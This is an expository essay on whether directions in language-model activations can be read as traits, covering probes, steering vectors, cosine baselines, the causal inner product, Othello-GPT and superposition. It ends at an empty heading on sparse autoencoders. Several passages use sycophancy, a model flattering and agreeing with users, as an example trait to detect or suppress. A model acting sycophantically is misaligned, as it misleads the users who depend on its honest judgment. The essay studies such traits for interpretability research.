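# Directions in the activations of large models, and whether they can be read as traits

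## Activations, directions and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It does this in many stages of arithmetic, and at every stage it holds long lists of numbers. Researchers call such a list an activation and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some directions in that space correlate with properties people can name, such as the truth of a statement or the warmth of a review. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally represent properties this way. Some researchers go further and name directions after character traits, such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user.

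Measuring a direction requires access to a model's activations, so most work on traits uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of these models have about 7 to 70 billion parameters, and results about them may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

### From text to vectors

Most language models use the transformer architecture. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain it by following one token, a word or fragment of a word, through the network. The model first looks up the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers (a vector), in a table. The embedding for "bank" is the same whether the text is about loans or rivers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes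 each token's vector separately. If "water", "mud" and "fish" appear shortly before "bank", the attention blocks can shift its vector towards the riverside sense. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Each block computes an output from the vector it receives and adds that output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. Every token has its own residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

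A text of 200 tokens in a model of 32 layers yields 6,400 vectors, one per token per layer, and researchers must choose which of them to use to represent the text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take the vector at the last token, from a layer a little under halfway through the model. For traits, a common method is to average over all the tokens of the model's reply. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, study models that produce images as well as text. They use the last token of a sentence but average over all the tokens of an image. Two papers can therefore both report "the sentiment direction" of the same model but have measured it at different tokens or layers.

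The word "embedding" is used in two senses. Strictly, embedding space is the space of the input vectors, before any layer has acted on them. But Elhage and colleagues note that people often call residual-stream vectors "embeddings" at every depth. They avoid this usage because the stream at one token often carries information about other tokens too. The two senses are easy to confuse because the stream starts out as the embedding and keeps the same number of dimensions throughout. The difference matters a lot for traits because a trait like flattery is a property of a reply to somebody, which no fixed vector for a single word could capture. Trait directions are found in the activation space of later layers, where the vectors depend on context.

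Researchers look at directions rather than single numbers on the list because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the model doesn't depend on the particular coordinates used for the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no general reason to expect the 1,207th number to mean anything by itself. Researchers measure lengths and angles, which the rotation preserves.

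### Projection and cosine

The basic tool is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The dot product of (4, 3, 1) and (1, −1, 1) is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which has length 1 and the same direction as the original.

The projection of an activation onto a direction is its dot product with the direction's unit vector. It measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and is negative if the activation points the opposite way. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions. Doubling an activation therefore doubles its projection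 but doesn't change its cosine similarity with the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses cosine similarity to check how well a direction matches the individual pairs of examples it was computed from.

### Three operations

The simplest way to get a direction is the difference of means. Researchers run texts that have some property and texts that lack it through the model, average the activations of each set, and subtract one average from the other. Zeng and colleagues do this with 100 pairs per concept, built from sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", which differ only in the last word.

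Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, averaging (4, 3, 1) for favourable reviews and (1, −1, 1) for unfavourable ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The favourable average projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 and the unfavourable one to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The midpoint is 2.3.

Suppose a new review has the activation (2, 1, 5). Its projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, just below the midpoint, so we would classify it as unfavourable, but only barely. The 5 is by far the largest number in the activation, but it does not affect the projection because the two averages do not differ in that entry. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) scores inputs the same way, so the larger the projection, the more the input counts as having the property.

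Steering changes the activation by adding a multiple of the direction at some layer while the model runs. The remaining layers then compute from the altered vector. Adding twice the unit vector to (2, 1, 5) gives (3.2, 2.6, 5), which projects to 4.0, well over on the favourable side. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual practice for traits, which is to make the addition at every token the model generates, with a positive multiplier to strengthen the trait and a negative one to weaken it. The addition is guaranteed to move the projection, but somebody has to inspect the text to see how it changed. If the multiplier is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Zeng and colleagues ran their tests just past that point to find the usable range.

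A linear probe is a small classifier that learns one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a threshold, so that the weighted sum separates examples with a property from examples without it. The weights form a vector, so they also give a direction. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) takes some of its candidate directions from probe weights, and cautions that a direction good for decoding may not be the best one for steering.

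In the three-number example, the difference of means and a good probe can point in different directions. Suppose that among reviews of the same kind, the first entry has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the entries vary independently. Along the difference of means, the two averages are 5 apart and reviews of one kind have a standard deviation of about 2, so the gap is 2.5 standard deviations. A good probe gives the noisy first entry little weight, and its direction is near (0.08, 1, 0). Along that direction the averages are only 4.2 apart, but the standard deviation is about 1, so the gap is 4.1 standard deviations and the probe is the better detector.

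Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this matters in real models. They took three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and built a graded series of directions for each concept, running from one that corrects for scatter, as the probe above does, to the plain difference of means. For a fair comparison, they set the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means than those that worked best for detection, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They computed their directions by formula, so the result may not hold for trained probes. Still, it casts doubt on the phrase "the truthfulness direction", even for a single layer of a single model, because the best direction depends on whether one wants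 to read truthfulness or change it.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several other methods for finding a direction, including one that subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts and one that takes the main axis of variation among many such differences. Different methods can produce different directions for the same concept.

A raw projection means little outside its own model and layer. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance per dimension among examples of one kind was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. A projection of 4.8 could be very large in the Llama model and negligible in the Gemma model, so they set steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

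### What chance looks like in 4,096 dimensions

Researchers usually compare two directions by taking their cosine, which is informative only relative to the values expected by chance. Intuition from three dimensions is misleading here. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) illustrates that in three dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so 70% of random pairs would have a cosine more than 0.3 away from zero.

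The cosine between two random directions tends to be closer to zero when there are more dimensions. If we choose coordinates so that one direction is the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and no entry is favoured over the rest, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always almost perpendicular. At 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of around 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and treats any cosine within three standard deviations of zero as compatible with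 chance. At 4,096 dimensions, that means a cosine within about 0.05 of zero.

A cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero in this activation space, so two random directions would essentially never produce it, even though the value looks small to anyone used to correlations in psychology.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence that two vectors represent separate traits, because unrelated random vectors in a high-dimensional space also have small cosines. Lambert describes a set of vectors for the Big Five, the standard five-factor description of human personality, and takes the small cosines between different factors to confirm that the factors correspond to roughly independent directions. Those cosines are equally compatible with vectors that have little to do with personality. The cosine of −0.843 between the vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" is much better evidence that the method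 has picked up something, since chance would not produce it.

Activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone, so the chance comparison above, which assumes arrows pointing in any direction, does not fit them. In one 8-billion-parameter model, Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.75 between the activations of two random text tokens. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports background values from 0.49 to 0.997 across twelve small models. A large shared offset is enough to produce such values. Adding 100 to the third entry of both averages in the worked example raises their cosine from 0.23 to 0.999, but the difference between them is still (3, 4, 0). A high cosine between two raw activations may therefore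 show only that both came from the same model. The difference of means avoids this problem, as Zeng and colleagues note, because subtraction removes any constant offset.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extracted vectors for a large set of concept words from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model by subtracting a common baseline. The cosines between pairs of these vectors averaged close to zero, as they would for random vectors, but their standard deviation was 0.281, about twenty times what would be expected by chance in 5,376 dimensions. Directions extracted from one model resemble or oppose each other far more than random directions do, so a cosine of 0.3 between two of them is not unusual.

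Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show that how unusual a cosine is depends on the random directions used for comparison. They took a direction meant to counter sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, an open model, and measured its cosine with three kinds of random direction. The standard deviation was 0.014 for arbitrary directions, as the theory predicts, and 0.34 for random directions confined to the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. It was 0.58 for directions rebuilt from the same pairs of examples, with the order of subtraction chosen at random for each pair. This scrambling was supposed to remove the concept, yet a quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. The figures are for one behaviour in one model, though they found similar spreads in other layers and in a second Qwen model. A cosine of 0.3 is good evidence that the match is not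 between arbitrary directions, but weak evidence that the two directions share a concept, because they may share only a method of construction or the few dimensions in which the activations vary most.

It is easy to get a direction. Any two sets of texts with different average activations will yield one, whether the sets differ in honesty, length or how often they mention the weather, and whoever sorted the texts chooses its name. Calling a direction a trait is a bigger claim. Someone who calls a colleague a flatterer expects the colleague to flatter people at the next meeting too, including people the colleague has not met yet. When should a direction that researchers can measure, and even use to steer the model, be called a trait of the model?

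## What it means to say that a direction represents a concept

The linear representation hypothesis has several versions, and evidence for one version often does not support the others. Anyone who calls a direction a trait relies on at least one version.

### Word analogies

Research on single words did much to popularize the idea. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig studied the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. They found that "king" minus "queen" gave nearly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". This suggests that a single gender vector leads from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman".

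Researchers test such patterns with questions like "man is to woman as king is to what?" They subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", add the vector for "king", and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test but under 30% on BATS, a larger one. So whether GloVe represents a relation between words as a direction depends on the relation.

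### The strong and the weak version

The name "linear representation hypothesis" became common after *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), which stated that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues found the phrase in 2 papers from 2022 and 447 from 2025.

In 2024 Lewis Smith pointed out that the statement could mean two things. The strong version is that all the features a network uses are directions. A single counterexample refutes it, and researchers have found several, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is that some features are directions. This is almost certainly true, but Lee and colleagues argue that it is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some".

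The weak version also gives little support to any particular claim. Evidence that sentiment has a direction does not show that sycophancy has one, and evidence from one model may not hold for the next. Even the same word can stand for different features. One gender study in the survey examines whether "king" can be turned into "queen", while another examines gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". The largest group of papers in the survey's classification assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors. But citing the weak form to defend a sycophancy vector gives no reason to think that sycophancy in particular is linear.

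### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, split the hypothesis differently. For them a concept is anything about the output that can change while the rest stays the same, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes. Pairs like "king" and "queen" differ only in the concept, and they call these counterfactual pairs. They then distinguish three claims that people make about a concept:

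- Subspace: the differences within all the counterfactual pairs point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read off how probable each value of the concept is.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They show how the three are related at the end of the network, where the model chooses the next token. The model has a context vector, which represents the text so far, and an output vector for each token. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the context vector and the token's output vector. The token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

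Suppose "queen" scores 3 and "king" scores 2. Then "queen" is e³⁻² (about 2.7) times as likely as "king". The gap between the scores is the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two output vectors. If "woman" minus "man" points the same way as "queen" minus "king", the same direction determines the odds for both pairs. The subspace claim about output vectors therefore implies the measurement claim.

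Intervention is harder because the added vector must not change other concepts. Suppose each output vector has only two numbers, changing a word from male to female adds (1, 1), and changing it from English to French adds (1, 0). If we add (1, 1) to the context vector, "queen" gains 2 points on "king", but the French "roi" also gains 1 point on "king", so the model shifts towards French. If we add (0, 1) instead, "queen" gains 1 point on "king" and "roi" gains nothing. The direction for changing gender alone, (0, 1), is therefore 45 degrees away from the best direction for reading gender, (1, 1).

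### The causal inner product

That 45-degree angle depends on the coordinates, and Park and colleagues point out that training does not fix them. We could multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix and every context vector by a matrix that compensates, without changing any of the scores. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point in its definitions. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates or its angles.

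Park and colleagues therefore choose the angles so that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions. They call such concepts causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, since a word cannot undergo both.

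In the two-number example, each word's vector is some amount of the language direction (1, 0) plus some amount of the gender direction (1, 1). We could instead describe each word by those two amounts. The language direction is then still (1, 0), but the gender direction is (0, 1), so the two are perpendicular. The vector that steers gender alone also becomes (0, 1), so the reading and steering directions coincide. An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is the simplest one. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes all separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that reading and steering directions coincide under a causal inner product, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

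Nobody can list thousands of separable concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate the inner product from the vocabulary. They assume that if you draw a word at random, learning that it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a woman. Their formula for the inner product of two vectors u and v is uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This shrinks the directions along which output vectors vary a lot and stretches those along which they vary little, which statisticians call whitening. Other formulas would also fit the assumption, because it leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 because they had no principle for choosing other values.

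Park, Choe and Veitch tested the framework on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using counterfactual pairs from a word analogy dataset. On their poster, they report that for many concepts, including gender, plurals and translation, the differences within these pairs were more parallel to the concept's direction than the differences within random pairs were. According to Lee and colleagues, this did not hold for the relation between a part and its whole.

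Critics have criticized both the choice of pairs and the geometry. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) object that the method needs pairs of single tokens. No single token makes the statement "The earth is flat" untrue, for example. Token pairs are also ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead run contrasting prompts through the model, scale each difference in activations to a standard length, and add up the scaled differences, which is close to taking a difference of means.

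Their objection applies fully to traits, because no token is the sycophantic counterpart of another. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. This extension helps with categories of words, but flattering replies don't form such a category.

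*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the geometric evidence. Its main finding is that the perpendicularity reported in both papers by Park and his co-authors appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and Lee and colleagues add that whitening can produce near-perpendicular vectors even when the concepts are not separable. Perpendicularity is therefore weak evidence that a model represents concepts separately. The finding that counterfactual pairs are unusually parallel is better evidence, because those pairs were compared with random ones.

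### A claim that could turn out false

Lee and colleagues conclude that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They propose replacing it with many small claims, each of which must specify a model, a place in the model (usually a layer), a feature, a dataset, a way of measuring error and the largest error allowed.

Researchers must also specify, for each claim, whether they mean that the feature is decodable or that the model uses it. A feature is decodable if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an error below the limit. The model uses the feature if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. For example, a claim that a trait is decodable might be that, at layer 16 of a particular 8-billion-parameter model, a linear probe separates flattering replies from frank ones in a given set of 1,000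 conversations with at most 5% error. This claim is testable because it could easily turn out false. Even if it is true, the model may not use that information when it writes its replies.

Decoding a concept from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, though the two are easy to confuse. Researchers train the probe from outside the model, and it can pick up anything in the activations that correlates with the label. Park and colleagues give the example of French texts that are disproportionately about men. A probe for gender trained on such texts may partly detect French. A powerful probe may even learn to do the task on its own instead of revealing what the network has computed, so researchers compare its accuracy with its accuracy on control tasks or on an untrained network.

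A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that no linear probe can extract. Even a successful probe may find only part of the information. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) studies the stronger claim that a small linear subspace contains all the information about a concept, so that deleting the subspace would remove the concept. For verbal number, the difference between "walks" and "walk", deleting the subspace removed most of the information by the paper's own measure.

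### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known test of these distinctions uses a small network that plays the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. The network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

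Its makers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that non-linear probes misread only 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights, while linear probes did little better than chance. The network appeared to track the board, but not to represent the state of each square as a direction.

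Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network, which has 8 layers and 512 numbers per activation. They changed only the labels used by the earlier probes, classifying squares as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty.

| What the probe reads | Start of the network | Fourth layer | Best layer |
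|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty (linear) | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty (non-linear) | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty (linear) | 90.9% | 99% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game, without using the activations, would score 61.8%, so the linear probe for colours starts out barely above this baseline.

The choice of labels affects whether a linear probe can use a direction. Suppose that, along some direction, activations lie at +1 when the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move and at −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Over a whole game, black and white discs both average about 0, so a linear probe cannot recover colour from this direction. A non-linear probe can do better by combining the direction with information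 about whose turn it is. The 75% accuracy is also about what one would expect from a probe that identifies every empty square and assigns colours at random to the rest, since over a game roughly half the squares are empty.

Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions". The network represented the board in terms other than black and white, which had seemed the obvious way to describe it. They also imagine a model of physics in which the square root of some neuron's value is the distance between two objects. One could say that the model represents distance non-linearly or the square of distance linearly, and there may be no fact that settles which description is right.

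The same difficulty arises for traits. Researchers pick labels such as "sycophantic" and "frank" because people find them natural. If a linear probe fails on these labels, there might still be a direction for a slightly different distinction, such as the one between agreeing with the user and agreeing with the user's political side. A probe that succeeds may have found a related distinction that usually coincides with the label.

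Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses its record of the board. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's vector for "mine" to the residual stream, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the added vector, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position over 1,000 test positions. With it, the average fell to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. This is strong evidence that the network uses the directions, because its predictions matched a specific board it had never received as input.

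A probe can decode information from a layer where the network does not use it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks and altered the board state represented in the activations, one layer at a time. In the 8-layer network, edits in the middle layers changed the predicted moves. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although a linear probe read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. The board was also readable in a single-layer network, about as accurately as in the first layer of the larger one, but altering it did not change the moves in the expected way. A researcher using only probes would have judged the last layers the best place to find the board.

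But a failed intervention at a single layer is not conclusive. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they intervened at enough layers, perhaps because information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream. The network may also have more than one way of reaching the same answer, and use the board in only some of them. From about the middle of the game, it often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so it seems to have a shortcut. Yet altering the represented board late in the game still changes the predictions to match, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99.

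### Which layers and which facts

The theory of Park and colleagues starts from the formula that turns a context vector into word probabilities, so it holds only for the vector at the end of the network. Most of the evidence comes from earlier layers. Lee and colleagues list studies of truthfulness, sentiment, political views and other features in which probes and steering worked best in the middle layers. One of these studies covered hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in a 28-layer model and had the best results at layer 15. Studies that found features in curved or other non-linear forms most often found them in the last layer, where we would expect directions under the theory.

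Lee and colleagues regard this gap as an open problem. Researchers have proposed reasons why middle layers carry better representations in general, but nobody has explained why those representations should be more linear. Trait directions usually come from these layers, so Park and colleagues' proofs do not apply to them. Evidence that a vector represents sycophancy therefore has to come from experiments on sycophancy.

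Training data may explain part of the pattern. The survey describes work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who asked whether a single linear formula could turn GPT-J's or OLMo 7B's activation for any country into its activation for that country's capital, and likewise for other relations. Such formulas tended to work when the two names in a fact often occurred together in the training data and to fail when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. Earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues had found the same contrast between capitals and chief executives, even though the models had learned both kinds of fact well. A model can therefore learn a fact without representing it in a simple linear form in its activations.

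The finding is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequency causes the linear form. It also concerns pairs of names, so it gives no direct prediction for traits. But if frequency matters, a common behaviour such as politeness might have a cleaner direction than a rare one.

### Displacements and probes

Even when the layer, feature and dataset are fixed, "direction" can refer to two different things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes displacements from probes. A displacement is a difference between activations, such as the difference of means. A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number. A computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers often treat them as the same kind of thing.

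Under a change of units, a displacement behaves like the distance of a taxi ride, and a probe behaves like the price per unit of distance. Suppose the ride is 10 kilometres and the price is 2 euros per kilometre. If we switch to metres, the distance becomes 10,000 and the price becomes 0.002 euros per metre. The two numbers have to change in opposite ways to keep the fare at 20 euros.

Now suppose each activation has two numbers, and the displacement and the probe are both (1, 1). The probe's readout for this displacement is their dot product, 1 + 1 = 2, and their cosine is 1. If we multiply the first number in every activation by ten, the displacement becomes (10, 1), and the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readouts as before. The readout is still 0.1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 2, but the cosine is now 2 divided by the product of the two lengths, about 10.05 and 1.005, which is about 0.2.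 Changing only the units on one axis has put two vectors that pointed the same way nearly 80 degrees apart.

The film reviews from the previous section show the same effect in reverse. The difference of means was (3, 4, 0), and a good probe pointed near (0.08, 1, 0), because the first entry was three times as noisy as the second. The cosine between them is about 0.85. If we divide the first entry of every activation by 3, both entries become equally noisy. The difference of means is then (1, 4, 0) and the probe points in exactly the same direction, so how far the two disagree in this example depends entirely on the units.

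Rescaling an axis can also change the angle between two displacements. The displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but after the tenfold stretch they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. An axis with much larger values than the others can therefore make unrelated vectors look alike. The cosine between two trait vectors measures their similarity under a particular geometry, and most papers use the ordinary dot product without explaining why.

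Papers often treat probe weights and steering vectors interchangeably. For example, work by Bhalla and others, cited by Yao and colleagues, steers models with both and compares them by cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues say this comparison depends on a choice of geometry that should be stated, but they don't claim that such experiments are invalid.

People who compare directions by angle can reply that they mean the ordinary geometry of the model's own coordinates, in which rotations and uniform changes of scale preserve angles but stretching one axis can change them. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector is then meaningful. They can also argue for a particular geometry, as Park and colleagues do with the causal inner product. Critics can then dispute that choice directly, and Yao and colleagues think the argument about perpendicular concepts should focus on it.

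Another reply is that a trained model has one actual set of weights, and its angles are facts about those weights. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that such an angle comes from a single training run, and that researchers need to find it again in models trained from different random starting points before making a more general claim.

Whether the cosine between two directions is meaningful also depends on where in the model they are measured. An attention block takes dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. In a basic transformer, stretching every query along some axis and shrinking every key along it by the same factor leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This rescaling can change the cosine between two keys, so the cosine is not a property of what the model computes. The residual stream is unaffected, so the rescaling gives no reason to reject cosines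 there. Most trait directions come from the residual stream, so this is a fairly good defence of comparing them by angle.

When one vector is a probe and the other is a displacement, researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the readout instead of the cosine. In the stretched example the readout stayed at 2, so adding the displacement raises the probe's score by 2 in any coordinates. To judge whether 2 is a large increase, they can compare it with how much the probe's score varies across ordinary texts, since stretching the axis does not change those scores either.

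## Features that share space, and features that are not single directions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. A language model probably needs to represent many more properties of text than that. If it represents them as directions, some of the directions must overlap, so a projection onto one also picks up others. Researchers call this superposition. It makes a trait harder to read off a single direction, and some features do not lie along a single direction.

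### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network compressed the values of five made-up features into two numbers, then estimated all five values from those two numbers. For each feature, it took the dot product of the two numbers with the feature's direction, added a constant called a bias, and replaced the result with zero if it was negative. This last step, called the ReLU, is also common in larger networks.

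When the features were present in every input, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If the features are equally important, the pentagon is regular and neighbouring directions are 72° apart.

Overlapping directions interfere with each other. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Its readout is 1, but its two absent neighbours also get readouts of cos 72° = 0.31. The two features on the far side get cos 144° = −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. A bias of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' false readings. It would also reduce feature 1's readout to 0.69, but the network can compensate with longer direction vectors.

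Features are harder to recover when they occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each gets a readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them, is absent but gets a readout of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network wrongly recovers it and almost loses the two features that are present.

Sparse features can share dimensions because they rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 2.3% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, this rises to 81%. Elhage and colleagues show that the ReLU is also needed, because without it the interference from representing more features than there are dimensions always outweighs the benefit.

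A network may represent more features than it has dimensions and still drop others. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this a partial representation, as opposed to a full representation, where every feature gets a direction.

Superposition may explain why single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A neuron is one entry of an activation in a layer that applies an operation such as the ReLU to each entry separately. This makes the individual entries special, unlike those of the residual stream, so each neuron might represent one feature if there were enough neurons. Two neurons are too few for five features to have one each. If the first neuron lies along the direction of feature 1, then feature 1 raises it by 1, features 2 and 5 raise it by 0.31, and features 3 and 4 lower it by 0.81.

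A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two perpendicular features in two dimensions. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and do not interfere. The survey also describes work by Lecomte and others in which the random starting weights placed several features on one neuron and training left them there, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neurons can also be polysemantic because the features are not linear.

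All of these results come from networks whose features the researchers invented. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much they apply to real networks, where nobody has a list of the features.

### How many features fit in a layer

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many features a model can store in superposition. They distinguish two properties that people often treat as equivalent. Features are linearly represented if every activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. They are linearly accessible if linear probes can also recover those values.

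Storing features takes more dimensions if linear probes must be able to recover their values. Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are present in any one input. The number of dimensions needed is proportional to k times a logarithm if the decoder may use any method, and roughly proportional to k² if it must be linear. In both cases m appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

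The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of the number of features present, because interference from each feature adds up. If k features are present and a probe may be off by at most ε, each feature can contribute an error of only about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have cosines of about 1/√d, so d has to be about k²/ε², times a logarithm because there are many pairs of directions. Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement can do much better.

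Their result covers the worst case, and typical inputs need fewer dimensions. If 20 interfering features in 4,096 dimensions each had a cosine of 0.047 with the probe (three standard deviations from zero), all with the same sign, they would add 0.94 to the readout, almost as much as the feature itself. With random cosines, they would mostly cancel, and their total would typically be about 0.07. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for any given set of k features, a number of dimensions proportional to k times a logarithm is enough with high probability. A projection can therefore be accurate on most inputs but badly wrong on a few combinations of features, which is a problem for anyone using it to catch rare behaviour.

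The capacity also depends on details of the layer. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses layers that compute whether several features are present together. It finds that one choice of bias reduces the number of features such a layer can handle to its fourth root, so a layer that could have handled a million features would handle about 32. These results concern which arrangements are possible, and training may not find the best one.

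Garg and colleagues also show that two features can have similar directions without causing errors. A feature's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the *probes* for other features, but not to those features' directions. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. The probe (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.67) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". So a high cosine between two trait directions does not show that a model confuses the traits.

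Superposition can also make a linear probe do badly on a feature that is present. In an example from Shi and colleagues, one number stores two yes-or-no features. It is 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. When both features are rare, you can almost always tell which one is present from the number's sign. Yet the best linear probe for either feature explains only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are.

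### How a sparse autoencoder works

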